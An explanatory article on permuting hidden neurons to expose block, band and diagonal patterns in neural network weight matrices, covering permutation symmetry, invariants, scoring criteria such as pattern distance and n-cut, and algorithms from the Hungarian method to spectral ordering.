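# Reordering Neurons to Reveal Block and Diagonal Structure in Neural Network Weight Matrices

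## What does reordering neurons change, and what does it leave alone?

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, tables of numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. The units between input and output are called hidden neurons, and a matrix lists them in an arbitrary order, so a picture of it can look like noise even when the connections follow a simple pattern. Reordering means listing the same neurons in a different order, without changing the value of any weight, in the hope that the large weights will gather into blocks or along a diagonal.

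The technique is much older than deep learning. In *Matrix Reordering Methods for Table and Network Visualization*, Behrisch, Bach and colleagues (2016) note that people have drawn tables as shaded grids for almost a century, in biology, neurology and social science among other fields. Their survey collects reordering methods from statistics, bioinformatics and graph theory, where the same problem goes by names such as seriation and linear arrangement. Reordering a neural network is more complicated than reordering an ordinary data table because each hidden neuron appears in two matrices. Anyone who moves it in one must also move it in the other, or the result is a different network.

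### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network that shows the effect has a single hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs. The entry in row i and column j of W₁ is the weight from input j to hidden neuron i, so row i holds all of that neuron's incoming weights. The bias b₁ adds a constant to each neuron's value, and the activation function φ then acts on each value separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Column i of W₂ holds neuron i's outgoing weights, one for each output. Each hidden neuron therefore corresponds to a row of W₁, an entry of b₁ and a column of W₂.

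A heatmap draws a matrix as a grid of cells, one per entry, coloured by the entry's size and sign. Readers notice patches and lines of neighbouring cells, and the order of the rows and columns determines which cells are neighbours. Training usually starts from random weights, drawn in the same way for every neuron in a layer, so no position in the layer is special. Neurons that develop similar connections therefore end up scattered across the layer.

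To write a reordering as algebra, take a permutation matrix P, a square grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row and every column. The product PW₁ has the rows of W₁ in a new order. The product W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged, has the columns of W₂ in that same new order. Pᵀ also undoes P, so that PᵀP = I, the identity matrix. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, replace W₁, b₁ and W₂ by PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ and keep b₂ as it was. The new network computes

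```
  W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂
= W₂Pᵀ φ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂      P is a common factor
= W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂        φ acts on each neuron separately
= W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂           PᵀP = I
```

which is f(x) again, for every input. Only the step that moves P outside φ depends on the kind of network. Because φ applies one and the same function to every neuron, it makes no difference whether the shuffling happens before φ or after it.

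*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats each hidden neuron as a triple of incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The layer's contribution to the output is a sum with one term per triple, so reordering the triples does not change it. This kind of reordering, applied to incoming and outgoing weights alike, is a compensated permutation. It changes only where the parameters are stored (Jacobson, 2024, *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*).

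A layer of n neurons can be numbered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways, and every numbering gives a copy of the same network. Four neurons have 24 numberings, ten have 3,628,800, and for 512 the count has 1,167 digits. In *Understanding and Collapsing Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Sorensen (2020) trained 1,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a layer of 512 neurons, sorted the neurons of each by a fixed rule, and found no two classifiers that coincided. This is unsurprising, because two separate training runs would have had to produce the same 400,000 or so numbers.

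Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the permutation symmetry to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Soon afterwards, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* worked out the algebra of permutations and sign flips for networks with the tanh activation. The survey also explains why individual neurons are worth arranging, by comparison with a network that has no φ. Without φ, any invertible matrix G could replace P, with GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ as the new weights, and every neuron could become an arbitrary mixture of the others without changing the output. A pattern among individual neurons would then depend on an arbitrary choice of mixture. An elementwise φ rules out most of these mixtures and leaves mainly the order free.

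Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves a ReLU network's function. Deng and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of regular maps, these rescalings and the permutations are the only maps of the whole parameter space that do so. In a heatmap, a permutation moves a row of W₁ without changing its colours, but a rescaling makes the row brighter or dimmer, so a row's overall brightness is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network.

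### Four neurons, scrambled and sorted

An example network has four inputs (x1 to x4), four hidden ReLU neurons (n1 to n4) and two outputs (y1 and y2). The hidden biases b₁ are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the output biases b₂ are zero.

```
            W₁                            W₂
      x1  x2  x3  x4                n1  n2  n3  n4
n1     0   0   1   4          y1     0   1   0   2
n2     3  -2   0   0          y2     3   0   1   0
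n3     0   0   3  -2
n4     2   5   0   0
```

Neurons n2 and n4 receive only x1 and x2, and neurons n1 and n3 receive only x3 and x4. Listing the neurons in the order n2, n4, n1, n3 puts each pair together. The matrix P for this order has its 1s in column 2 of row 1, column 4 of row 2, column 1 of row 3 and column 3 of row 4.

```
            PW₁                           W₂Pᵀ
      x1  x2  x3  x4                n2  n4  n1  n3
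n2     3  -2   0   0          y1     1   2   0   0
n4     2   5   0   0          y2     0   0   3   1
n1     0   0   1   4
n3     0   0   3  -2
```

Both matrices now have two blocks, which show that the network consists of two smaller networks side by side. One computes y1 from x1 and x2, and the other computes y2 from x3 and x4.

An example input illustrates that the reordered network computes the same function. For x = (1, 2, 1, 0), the original neurons n1 to n4 have the values 2, −1, 3 and 11 before ReLU and 2, 0, 3 and 11 after it, and the outputs are 22 and 9. In the reordered network, the values after ReLU are 0, 11, 2 and 3, and the outputs are again 22 and 9. Reordering W₁ and b₁ but not W₂ would have given outputs of 17 and 2.

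Of the 24 possible orders, four put the blocks on the diagonal, since the two neurons inside each block can change places. Four more list n1 and n3 first and put the blocks in the other two corners. The remaining 16 break up at least one pair.

### Free axes and labelled axes

In the example, reordering the neurons alone produced solid blocks only because x1 and x2 were already next to each other. If n2 and n4 had received x1 and x3 instead, getting solid blocks would have required reordering the inputs too.

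Hidden neurons can be reordered freely because their order carries no meaning. Inputs and outputs usually have labels. A column of W₁ may belong to a particular pixel or token (a word or piece of a word), and a row of W₂ to a particular class, such as "cat". Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) built networks that take other networks' weights as input. In *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, they separate the two cases and call the assumption that inputs and outputs are unordered too strong for most purposes. When they treat convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, they allow the channels to be reordered but not the positions inside a filter, because those positions stand for places in the image. An analyst can still rearrange a labelled axis for display, as long as the labels move with it and the network receives its inputs in the matching order. However, the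 old order, in which neighbouring columns were neighbouring pixels, is then no longer visible. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) used an algorithm to reorder the neurons in a table of their average activations for each class, but kept the classes in one order so that different groups of neurons remained comparable.

Deeper networks have more hidden layers that can be reordered, but each reordering changes two weight matrices. In a network with two hidden layers, if the permutation matrices P₁ and P₂ reorder the first and second hidden layers, the weight matrices become P₁W₁, P₂W₂P₁ᵀ and W₃P₂ᵀ. Sorensen gives the general rule that each hidden layer has its own permutation, the input and output orders stay fixed, and the number of equivalent numberings is the product of the factorials of the hidden layer sizes. Hidden layers of four and three neurons therefore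 allow 4! × 3! = 144 numberings.

A network with two hidden layers thus has three weight matrices but only two orders to choose. Choosing P₁ to reveal structure in W₁ also fixes the column order of W₂, so only the rows of W₂ can still be reordered. An order that reveals structure in one matrix may obscure it in the next. But an order chosen from W₁ alone can also put W₂ into blocks, as in the four-neuron example. In a trained network that would be notable, because W₂ was not used to choose the order.

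Reordering is even more constrained in recurrent layers, whose neurons feed back into one another. The rows and columns of the recurrent matrix list the same neurons, so the same permutation must apply to both, and W becomes PWPᵀ. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) measures how close such a layer comes to passing signals in one direction only. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, it uses the smallest share of weight below the diagonal across all numberings, rather than the share in the matrix's original order.

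Some designs remove the freedom to reorder neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists sparse networks and linear residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a network with fixed sparse wiring, each position in a layer has its own set of permitted connections, so neurons can't be swapped freely. Transformers have their own symmetries, which vary by component.

### What no permutation can change

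The two versions of W₁ in the example contain the same sixteen numbers, eight of them zero. Each neuron's row keeps the same entries, so its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is also unchanged. The row norms for n1 to n4 are √17, √13, √13 and √29 in any order. The column norms stay the same because each column still contains the same four entries. The Frobenius norm, which is the same quantity for the whole matrix, stays at √72.

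Reordering also preserves the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a special set of perpendicular directions. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and since (PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW, they stay the same. In the example they are about 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.1 before and after. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, so it stays the same too. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, prove the corresponding statement for the columns of an output matrix. They study permuting those columns alone, which preserves all of these quantities but changes the function, so two networks can have the same values for all of them and still compute different functions.

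Reordering also leaves the connections unchanged. In the scrambled W₁, n2 and n4 already shared their inputs and had no weight from x3 or x4. A reader could have found the two groups by comparing the rows one by one, but reordering makes them easier to see. A reader who keeps the list n2, n4, n1, n3 can restore the original matrix exactly, so reordering creates no new information about the network. Two neurons are next to each other in the heatmap only because of the order in which they are listed.

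For the same reason, reordering cannot create new zeros. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (Ermakov, 2026) gives the example of a matrix uuᵀ, in which every entry is the product of two numbers from one list u. The matrix has rank one, which makes it very simple by the usual measure. But if u has no zeros, the matrix has none either, so no ordering of its rows and columns can produce a region of zeros.

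### Blocks, bands and diagonals

Ermakov describes a pattern by a mask, a grid of the same shape as the matrix with a 1 wherever the pattern allows large entries and a 0 everywhere else. For a matrix of six rows and six columns, three masks look like this:

```
block-diagonal        band                  diagonal
1 1 0 0 0 0           1 1 0 0 0 0           1 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0 0           1 1 1 0 0 0           0 1 0 0 0 0
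0 0 1 1 0 0           0 1 1 1 0 0           0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0           0 0 1 1 1 0           0 0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 1           0 0 0 1 1 1           0 0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 1 1           0 0 0 0 1 1           0 0 0 0 0 1
```

A matrix is block-diagonal when its large entries all lie in blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of rows connects to its own group of columns. The blocks can differ in size and need not be square. In W₂Pᵀ above, each is one row high and two columns wide. Large entries outside these blocks, in what Behrisch and colleagues call off-diagonal blocks, connect one group to another.

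In a band, the large entries lie in a strip around the diagonal. Row i has them only in columns j with |i − j| ≤ w, where w is the half-width of the strip (1 in the picture). Neighbouring rows have large entries in some of the same columns, while the first and last rows have none in common. In a weight matrix, the neurons then form a sequence in which each connects to a slightly later stretch of the inputs than the one before. *ReorderBench* (2024), a benchmark for reordering algorithms, pairs blocks with clusters and bands with paths. Behrisch and colleagues warn, however, that some algorithms pull all non-zero entries towards the diagonal without revealing any structure inside the strip, and they count this as an anti-pattern.

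A diagonal is both a band with w = 0 and a set of blocks of size one. Each row has one large entry, and no two rows have it in the same column, so neurons and inputs match one to one. Whatever the matching, ordering the neurons by their matched inputs puts the large entries on the diagonal.

When both axes can be reordered, none of these patterns fully determines the order. Rows can be swapped within a block, blocks of equal size can be swapped with each other, and a band can run in either direction, all without moving any entry outside the mask. Two analysts may therefore publish different orders for the same matrix even though they found the same structure.

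## What makes one ordering better than another?

Whether one ordering is better than another depends on the score used, and each score favours a particular structure. In the examples below, T is a small matrix with ones on and next to the diagonal, and B is a small matrix with ones in two blocks.

```
   T              B
1 1 0 0        1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0        1 1 0 0
0 1 1 1        0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1        0 0 1 1
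```

The rows stand for hidden neurons and the columns for inputs, and both axes are free.

### Weight outside a mask

The most general score takes a mask M of the expected pattern and adds up the squared weights that fall outside it. For a row order π and a column order σ, Ermakov defines

d_M(A; π, σ) = Σ (reordered A)ᵢⱼ², summed over all positions with Mᵢⱼ = 0

The smallest value over all row and column orders is the pattern distance d_M(A). It is zero exactly when some ordering fits every non-zero entry inside the mask. The explained pattern variance expresses the same result as a share of the total squared weight:

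ν_M(A) = 1 − d_M(A) / ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. The formula works for any mask, so it can score blocks, bands or a diagonal, but the analyst has to fix the number and size of the blocks or the width of the band beforehand. Weight matrices are rarely square, and for a rectangular one the band becomes a staircase from one corner to the opposite corner.

T contains ten ones. A band of half-width 1 has ten cells and holds them all, so ν = 1. Two 2×2 blocks have eight cells and hold eight of the ones at best, so ν = 0.8. For B, the block mask gives ν = 1, but so does the band, because it contains both blocks. Whenever one mask contains another, the larger one fits at least as well, and a mask that allows every position fits any matrix perfectly. Explained pattern variance alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a matrix has blocks or a band.

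Much of a large mask's advantage is simple coverage. The density ρ_M is the share of positions that the mask allows, which is 8/16 = 0.5 for the blocks and 10/16 = 0.625 for the band. Random row and column orders put a share ρ_M of the squared weight inside the mask on average, so the best ordering always explains at least that much. An explained pattern variance of 0.65 would be almost worthless for this band. Ermakov's density-normalised score corrects for coverage:

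s_M = d_M(A) / (‖A‖² × (1 − ρ_M)^(3/2))

Lower scores are better. If the exponent were 1, a random ordering would score 1 on average for any mask. With an exponent of 3/2, it scores 1.41 for the blocks and 1.63 for the band, so a dense mask has to improve more on chance coverage than a sparse mask does.

The correction does nothing for B as it stands, since d_M is zero for both masks and zero divided by anything is still zero. Ermakov shows that every mask containing a reordered copy of the true pattern ties in this way, and that choosing the sparsest of them is a separate convention. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, though. Replacing each zero in T and B with 0.1 gives these values:

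| Matrix | Mask | Squared weight outside | Explained pattern variance | Density-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | band | 0.06 | 0.994 | 0.026 |
| T | two blocks | 2.06 | 0.795 | 0.579 |
| B | band | 0.06 | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| B | two blocks | 0.08 | 0.990 | 0.028 |

The band scores higher than the blocks on explained pattern variance for both matrices. The band also has the higher density-normalised score for T, but the blocks score higher for B. An exponent of 1 would have left the two masks tied on B, because the small weights fill the cells outside each mask in proportion to their number.

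Ermakov calls the exponent a heuristic, and it does not always work. In a test on 540 matrices of 200 rows, each with a known pattern and added noise, the search reliably identified patterns of four or six blocks. For thin bands and for three blocks, it often chose a wider band or another mask. The search also cannot reject all the masks, so it returns the best candidate even when none of them describes the matrix.

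### Connections between groups

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division into groups and does not need a mask. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, apply it to a whole network at once. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, and whose edges have the absolute values of the weights as their strengths. Biases play no part. A node's degree is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave X, a division into k groups has

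n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, so the sum lies between 0 and k. Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes, with stronger edges more likely to be picked, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k.

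We can divide T into two groups, one with the first two rows and the first two columns, and the other with the rest. Two edges, each of strength 1, connect the groups, and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. The same division of B has an n-cut of zero.

A low n-cut corresponds to block structure. Because one group can include neurons from several layers, the n-cut covers all the weight matrices together, which avoids an order that shows the structure in one matrix but obscures it in the next. The order of neurons within a group doesn't affect the n-cut. To draw the heatmap, the analyst lists the neurons group by group.

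Dividing by volume discourages splits that cut off a few well-connected neurons. It does less to discourage splitting off a small group that has hardly any connections to the rest of the network, because such a group adds almost nothing to the sum. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero for this reason in networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because the low values did not describe the bulk of the network. The n-cut also depends on the number of groups, k, so values for different k are not directly comparable.

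### Distance between neighbouring neurons

Another approach is to ask only that similar neurons be next to each other. If wᵢ is the row of incoming weights of the neuron in place i, the score is

‖w₁ − w₂‖ + ‖w₂ − w₃‖ + … + ‖wₙ₋₁ − wₙ‖

and a smaller sum is better. Finding the best order is a travelling-salesman problem in which the neurons are the cities and the order is the route. The distance between two rows is the same however the columns are listed, so labelled inputs can stay where they are. The sum is 1 + √2 + 1 ≈ 3.4 for T and 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 for B. In B the whole length comes from the single jump between the blocks. A band produces many moderate steps instead.

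*Visualizing Neural Networks in the Traveling Salesman Problem*, an undated demonstration by nishio, reordered the 32 hidden neurons of a small network with eight inputs. The picture showed the layer dividing into two halves, each with its large weights on only half of the inputs. The idea came from a talk about restoring shredded images by placing similar strips side by side. *Eyeing the patterns* (2020), a survey of reordered heatmaps, covers both the travelling-salesman model and the bond energy algorithm, which looks for an ordering with a large sum of products of adjacent entries.

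Distances between whole rows can hide a similarity that involves only a few inputs. In *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters*, Lasfar and Tóth (2023) address this by calculating, at each position in the matrix, how similar the neuron's row is to the rows directly above and below it in that column and the two beside it. They scale the result so that 1 means identical. The score adds up the products of neighbouring similarities, with an exponent of 2 or 3 that favours compact patches, and the search looks for the ordering with the highest score. The patches can lie anywhere in the matrix, so one set of inputs can belong to several groups of neurons, which a block-diagonal mask does not allow.

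On simulated data with four known groups, patch seriation often recovered the groups whole or nearly so, while the other seriation methods that Lasfar and Tóth tried broke them into 14 to 33 pieces. They designed the data around the kind of local similarity that their score measures. They then reordered the hidden neurons of nine small networks that predict the flash points of chemicals, with 4, 6 or 8 hidden neurons and three different activation functions. The clearest patches appeared in the networks with four hidden neurons and in those with the logistic activation. Some neurons had large weights for chemical groups containing fluorine, oxygen or nitrogen. These results are weak evidence about trained networks in general, because the networks were tiny and Lasfar and Tóth chose by eye which reordered versions to show. The score also measures agreement between weights regardless of their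 size, so a patch can consist entirely of weights close to zero.

### Bandwidth and the diagonal

The bandwidth of a matrix is the greatest distance of any non-zero entry from the diagonal:

bandwidth(A) = max |i − j| over all positions with Aᵢⱼ ≠ 0

T and B both have a bandwidth of 1. The drawback of minimising bandwidth is that a single nonzero entry, however small, can determine its value. A weight of 0.01 in the top right corner of T would raise its bandwidth from 1 to 3 in the order shown, but would raise the squared weight outside the band only from 0 to 0.0001. An analyst therefore has to set small weights to zero first, and the result depends on the cut-off.

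Ermakov compared bandwidth and pattern distance as criteria on scrambled, noisy bands in matrices of 500 rows. The bandwidth was 494 before reordering. An algorithm designed to reduce bandwidth lowered it to 399 but put only 27% of the squared weight inside the intended band. A search on pattern distance put 64% inside, although the bandwidth was still 492. For trained networks, which have few exact zeros, pattern distance is the more useful criterion.

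The 2-SUM criterion multiplies the coupling between each pair of neurons in a layer by the squared distance between their positions in the order, then adds up the results. It needs no cut-off or band width. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) lists neurons in the Fiedler order, which comes from an approximate solution to the problem of minimizing this sum. In that order, average coupling formed a diagonal band that was absent from the original order, and it fell as the distance between neurons grew, whereas in a random order it stayed flat. Any method that places strongly coupled neurons near each other would produce some decline even in a matrix of random numbers, so the comparison confirms that the ordering worked but cannot show that training created the structure.

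When the expected pattern is a one-to-one match, the natural score is the sum along the diagonal,

A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + Aₙₙ

taken after reordering and usually with absolute or squared weights. The largest possible sum is 4 for T and also 4 for B, because the score ignores everything off the diagonal. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026) avoids this by dividing the absolute value of the sum by the Frobenius norm, which gives 1.26 for T, 1.41 for B and 2 for a 4×4 matrix with ones on the diagonal alone.

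A common way of matching neurons between networks also maximises a diagonal sum. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector, then matches the neurons of each network to a shared set of average neurons to minimise the total squared distance. The choice of matching doesn't change the lengths of these vectors, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the diagonal sum of the table of dot products between every neuron and every average neuron.

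This score is useless for a recurrent layer, where the same permutation has to reorder the rows and columns. A weight from a neuron to itself stays on the diagonal under every ordering, and no other weight can move there. For two neurons connected only to each other, separate row and column orders could put both weights on the diagonal, but a shared order never can.

### Squares, signs and scale

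How the analyst prepares the matrix can change which weights dominate a score. *Eyeing the patterns* names poor preprocessing before rearrangement as a common flaw in heatmaps.

One choice is whether the score adds the absolute values of the weights or their squares. One weight of 10 counts as much as ten weights of 1 with absolute values, and ten times as much with squares. Filan and colleagues use absolute values for the n-cut, and *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* uses them for its measure of one-directional flow. Ermakov's method accepts either squared or unsquared entries. Unsquared entries suit a pattern whose entries have a higher average than the rest. Squares suit a pattern whose entries are larger in size but of either sign, because positive and negative weights would cancel if added directly.

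Signs also affect distances between neurons. In the four-neuron network of the previous section, n2 has incoming weights (3, −2, 0, 0) and n4 has (2, 5, 0, 0). They share both inputs, but the distance between them is √50 ≈ 7.1 because their weights from x2 have opposite signs. n2 is closer to n3, at √26 ≈ 5.1, even though those two share no inputs. The shortest path through all four neurons is n1, n2, n3, n4, which is the scrambled order the example started with. With absolute weights, the distance between n2 and n4 falls to √10 ≈ 3.2, and the shortest path becomes n4, n2, n3, n1, which reveals both blocks. Absolute or squared weights are therefore better for finding which neurons are connected to the same inputs, though signs are worth keeping when looking for neurons that respond alike.

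The third choice is how to scale each neuron, which is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying n4's incoming weights and bias by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 to compensate, would raise its share of the squared weight in W₁ from 40% to more than 98%. Any score of W₁ based on squares would then depend almost entirely on the position of that one row. Filan and colleagues faced this problem when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training could lower the score through rescaling alone, without making the network more modular. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined norm of √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. An analyst can apply the same normalisation before scoring a finished network. One drawback is that a neuron with little influence on the output then has as much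 weight in W₁ as any other, and its low influence is visible only in its small outgoing weights.

### Orderings that tie

Even with the score and the preparation fixed, the swaps and reversals from the previous section usually leave several orderings tied for best. A 4×4 matrix has 24 × 24 = 576 joint orderings of its rows and columns. Of these, 32 are perfect for B and the block mask, and only two are perfect for T and the band.

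Ermakov works out which orderings tie for patterns whose rows and columns share one order. With k blocks of b neurons each, (b!)ᵏ × k! orderings tie, or 82,944 for twelve neurons in three blocks of four. For a band narrow enough relative to the matrix, only two orderings tie. In an arrowhead, where one hub connects to every other neuron and the rest connect only to the hub and themselves, the hub is identifiable but the others have no meaningful order. These results assume every allowed position holds a non-zero weight, and zeros in those positions can create further ties.

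A block-diagonal heatmap shows which neurons share a block, but the order of neurons within a block and the order of the blocks have no meaning. In a band, closeness in the order is meaningful but direction is not, so calling one end the start of a sequence needs evidence from outside the matrix. A travelling-salesman path also has no meaningful direction, because its length is the same both ways. The path has to place every neuron next to another, so neighbours may have very different weights. Plotting the distance between neighbours' weights beside the heatmap would show where this happens.

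An analyst can make the order within each block meaningful by using a mask with a narrower band inside the block. Ermakov tested this on matrices built with such a pattern, starting from groups found by a standard clustering method. Refining the order with this mask kept the blocks intact, and it brought the order within them closer to the true one when the band was wide enough to determine it.

Noise also creates near-ties, in which quite different orderings have almost the same score. In Ermakov's tests on sparse networks with weak planted groups, divisions with better scores were no closer to the true groups. In such cases, a small difference in score is no reason to prefer one ordering over another. Ermakov compares orderings with measures that ignore exact ties. For bands, the measure is the absolute value of a rank correlation, so a reversed order counts as the same. For blocks, it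 is an index of agreement between groupings, which ignores the order of the groups and of their members.

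## How is a good ordering found among so many?

A layer of 512 neurons has far too many orderings to check one by one, and how hard it is to find a good one depends on the pattern. An exact algorithm can find the ordering with the best diagonal in a reasonable time, even for large layers. There is no known fast exact method for blocks and bands, so analysts use heuristics, which often find a good ordering but cannot guarantee the best one.

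### Matching rows to columns

When both axes are free and the score is the diagonal sum, the task is to pair each row with one column so that the paired entries have the largest total. This is the linear assignment problem. The obvious approach is to take the largest entry, cross out its row and column, and repeat. This greedy method can fail even on a 3×3 matrix:

```
9  8  1
8  3  1
1  1  1
```

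It takes the 9, which leaves 3 and 1, for a total of 13. Pairing row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1 gives 8 + 8 + 1 = 17.

The Hungarian algorithm finds a pairing that totals 17 and proves that no pairing does better. It gives every row and column a number, chosen so that no entry exceeds its row's number plus its column's number. A pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. The row numbers start at the largest entry in each row, here 9, 8 and 1, and the column numbers start at zero. The algorithm may pair a row with a column only where the entry equals the sum of their two numbers, so rows 1 and 2 can each pair only with column 1. It therefore lowers both row numbers by 1 and raises column 1's number by 1, which is the smallest change that allows a new pairing. The row numbers are now 8, 7 and 1, and the column numbers are 1,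 0 and 0. Row 1 can now pair with column 2, which leaves column 1 for row 2. The resulting pairing totals 17, which is also the sum of the row and column numbers, so no pairing can have a higher total.

For n rows the algorithm takes about n³ steps, or 134 million for 512 neurons. It can also find the best row order for any mask, including blocks and bands, if the columns stay in a fixed order, as labelled inputs often do. The squared weight that a row leaves outside the mask then depends only on where that row goes, so finding the best order is a linear assignment problem, as Ermakov proves. An analyst who moves only the hidden neurons can therefore find the best pattern distance exactly.

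### Why blocks and bands are harder

When both rows and columns can move, the best place for a row depends on where the columns are. Ermakov proves that finding the best arrangement for two equal blocks is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from minimum bisection, a classic NP-hard problem in which the nodes of a graph must be divided into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. A graph with m edges is turned into a matrix with m + 1 in every diagonal cell, a 1 in the two cells for each pair of connected nodes, and 0 elsewhere. The block problem is then to order the rows and columns so that the squared entries outside two blocks have the smallest sum. If the first half of the rows and the first half of the columns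 stand for different sets of nodes, at least two entries from the original diagonal fall outside the blocks and add at least 2(m + 1)² to the sum. All the edges together add at most 2m, so the best arrangement must have the same nodes in the first half of the rows as in the first half of the columns. The sum is then twice the number of edges between the two halves of the graph. A fast method for finding the best block arrangement would therefore solve minimum bisection too.

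Finding the order that puts the most weight within a band of half-width 1 is also NP-hard when the rows and columns share one order, because the best order is the heaviest path that visits every neuron once. Checking whether all the weight can fit inside the band is easy, but finding the best order is hard when some weight has to stay outside, as it almost always does in a trained network. Watanabe and Suzuki (2021), in *Deep Two-Way Matrix Reordering for Relational Data Analysis*, note that minimising bandwidth is NP-hard as well.

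NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and simple methods can handle a matrix with clean blocks. But guaranteeing the best ordering takes a lot of computation. For the related problem of arranging a table so that its entries shrink steadily away from the diagonal, Behrisch and colleagues cite methods that took 20 to 40 minutes to find the global optimum for up to 35 items.

### Sorting by an eigenvector

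The 2-SUM criterion becomes easy to minimise if the neurons' positions can be any real numbers instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Spectral ordering solves this easier problem and then sorts the neurons:

1. Make a symmetric table C of non-negative couplings between neurons, such as the similarity of their incoming weights.
2. Add up each row of C to get the neuron's degree, place the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the Laplacian L = D − C.
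3. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the Fiedler vector.
4. List the neurons in the order of their entries in this vector.

The method works because, for any positions x,

xᵀLx = Σ Cᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs of neurons

which is the 2-SUM score. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and belongs to the useless solution that puts every neuron in the same place. The next eigenvector gives the best positions that avoid this.

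If the rows and columns of T from the previous section list the same four neurons, its Fiedler vector is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Scrambling the neurons in T would scramble the vector's entries in the same way, so sorting the entries restores the band or its mirror image. For B the vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Sorting it separates the two blocks but doesn't order the neurons within each block, because their values are equal.

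Singular vectors can give the order for a rectangular weight matrix instead. Watanabe and Suzuki describe a method that approximates the matrix as a column of numbers times a row of numbers, then sorts the matrix's rows by the numbers in the column and its columns by the numbers in the row. Their own method trains a small neural network to compress each row and each column to one number, and to reconstruct each entry from the numbers for its row and column. Sorting by these numbers gives the order without assuming that each entry is approximately the product of two numbers.

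Spectral ordering is fast, taking about 0.02 seconds or less for 500 neurons in Ermakov's tests, but noise can overwhelm it. With a planted band of half-width 5, the Fiedler order alone removed about 10% of the squared weight outside the band at 500 neurons, and less than 4% at 1,000 or more. The noisy entries outside the band vastly outnumber those inside it, and they dominate the Laplacian.

### Finding groups

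Normalised spectral clustering applies the same idea to the n-cut. The table C now holds the absolute weights between all the nodes being grouped. The method finds the k solutions x of Lx = λDx with the smallest λ, instead of the ordinary eigenvectors of L. The D in this equation corresponds to the division by volume in the n-cut. Each neuron's entries in the k vectors become its coordinates.

If the network consists of k separate groups, all neurons in a group have the same coordinates. If the groups are less separate, their neurons form clouds of points, which the k-means algorithm divides into groups. It places k centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The eigenvectors solve a relaxed version of the n-cut problem exactly, but k-means is not guaranteed to find the best grouping.

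Hierarchical clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Each neuron starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. This produces a tree with the neurons as its leaves. Behrisch and colleagues note that the result depends on how the distance between groups is defined. Using the closest pair of members tends to produce long chains, the farthest pair produces compact groups, and the average is a compromise.

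A tree doesn't fully determine the order, because the two branches at each merge can swap places. A tree of n neurons allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ orders, which is 8 of the possible 24 for four neurons. Optimal leaf ordering chooses the one with the smallest total distance between neighbours. This is the same score as in the travelling-salesman problem, but the tree restricts the choice enough that an exact solution is practical. One algorithm that Behrisch and colleagues cite takes time proportional to n² log n. However, the clustering never revisits an early merge, so two neurons that belong together may end up in distant branches.

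### Improving an order step by step

The remaining methods start with an order and try to improve its score. The simplest method swaps two neurons whenever that improves the score and stops when no swap does. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 possible swaps, and Ermakov gives a formula that scores all of them with two matrix multiplications. The search can still stop at a local minimum, an order that no single swap improves even though a very different order is better.

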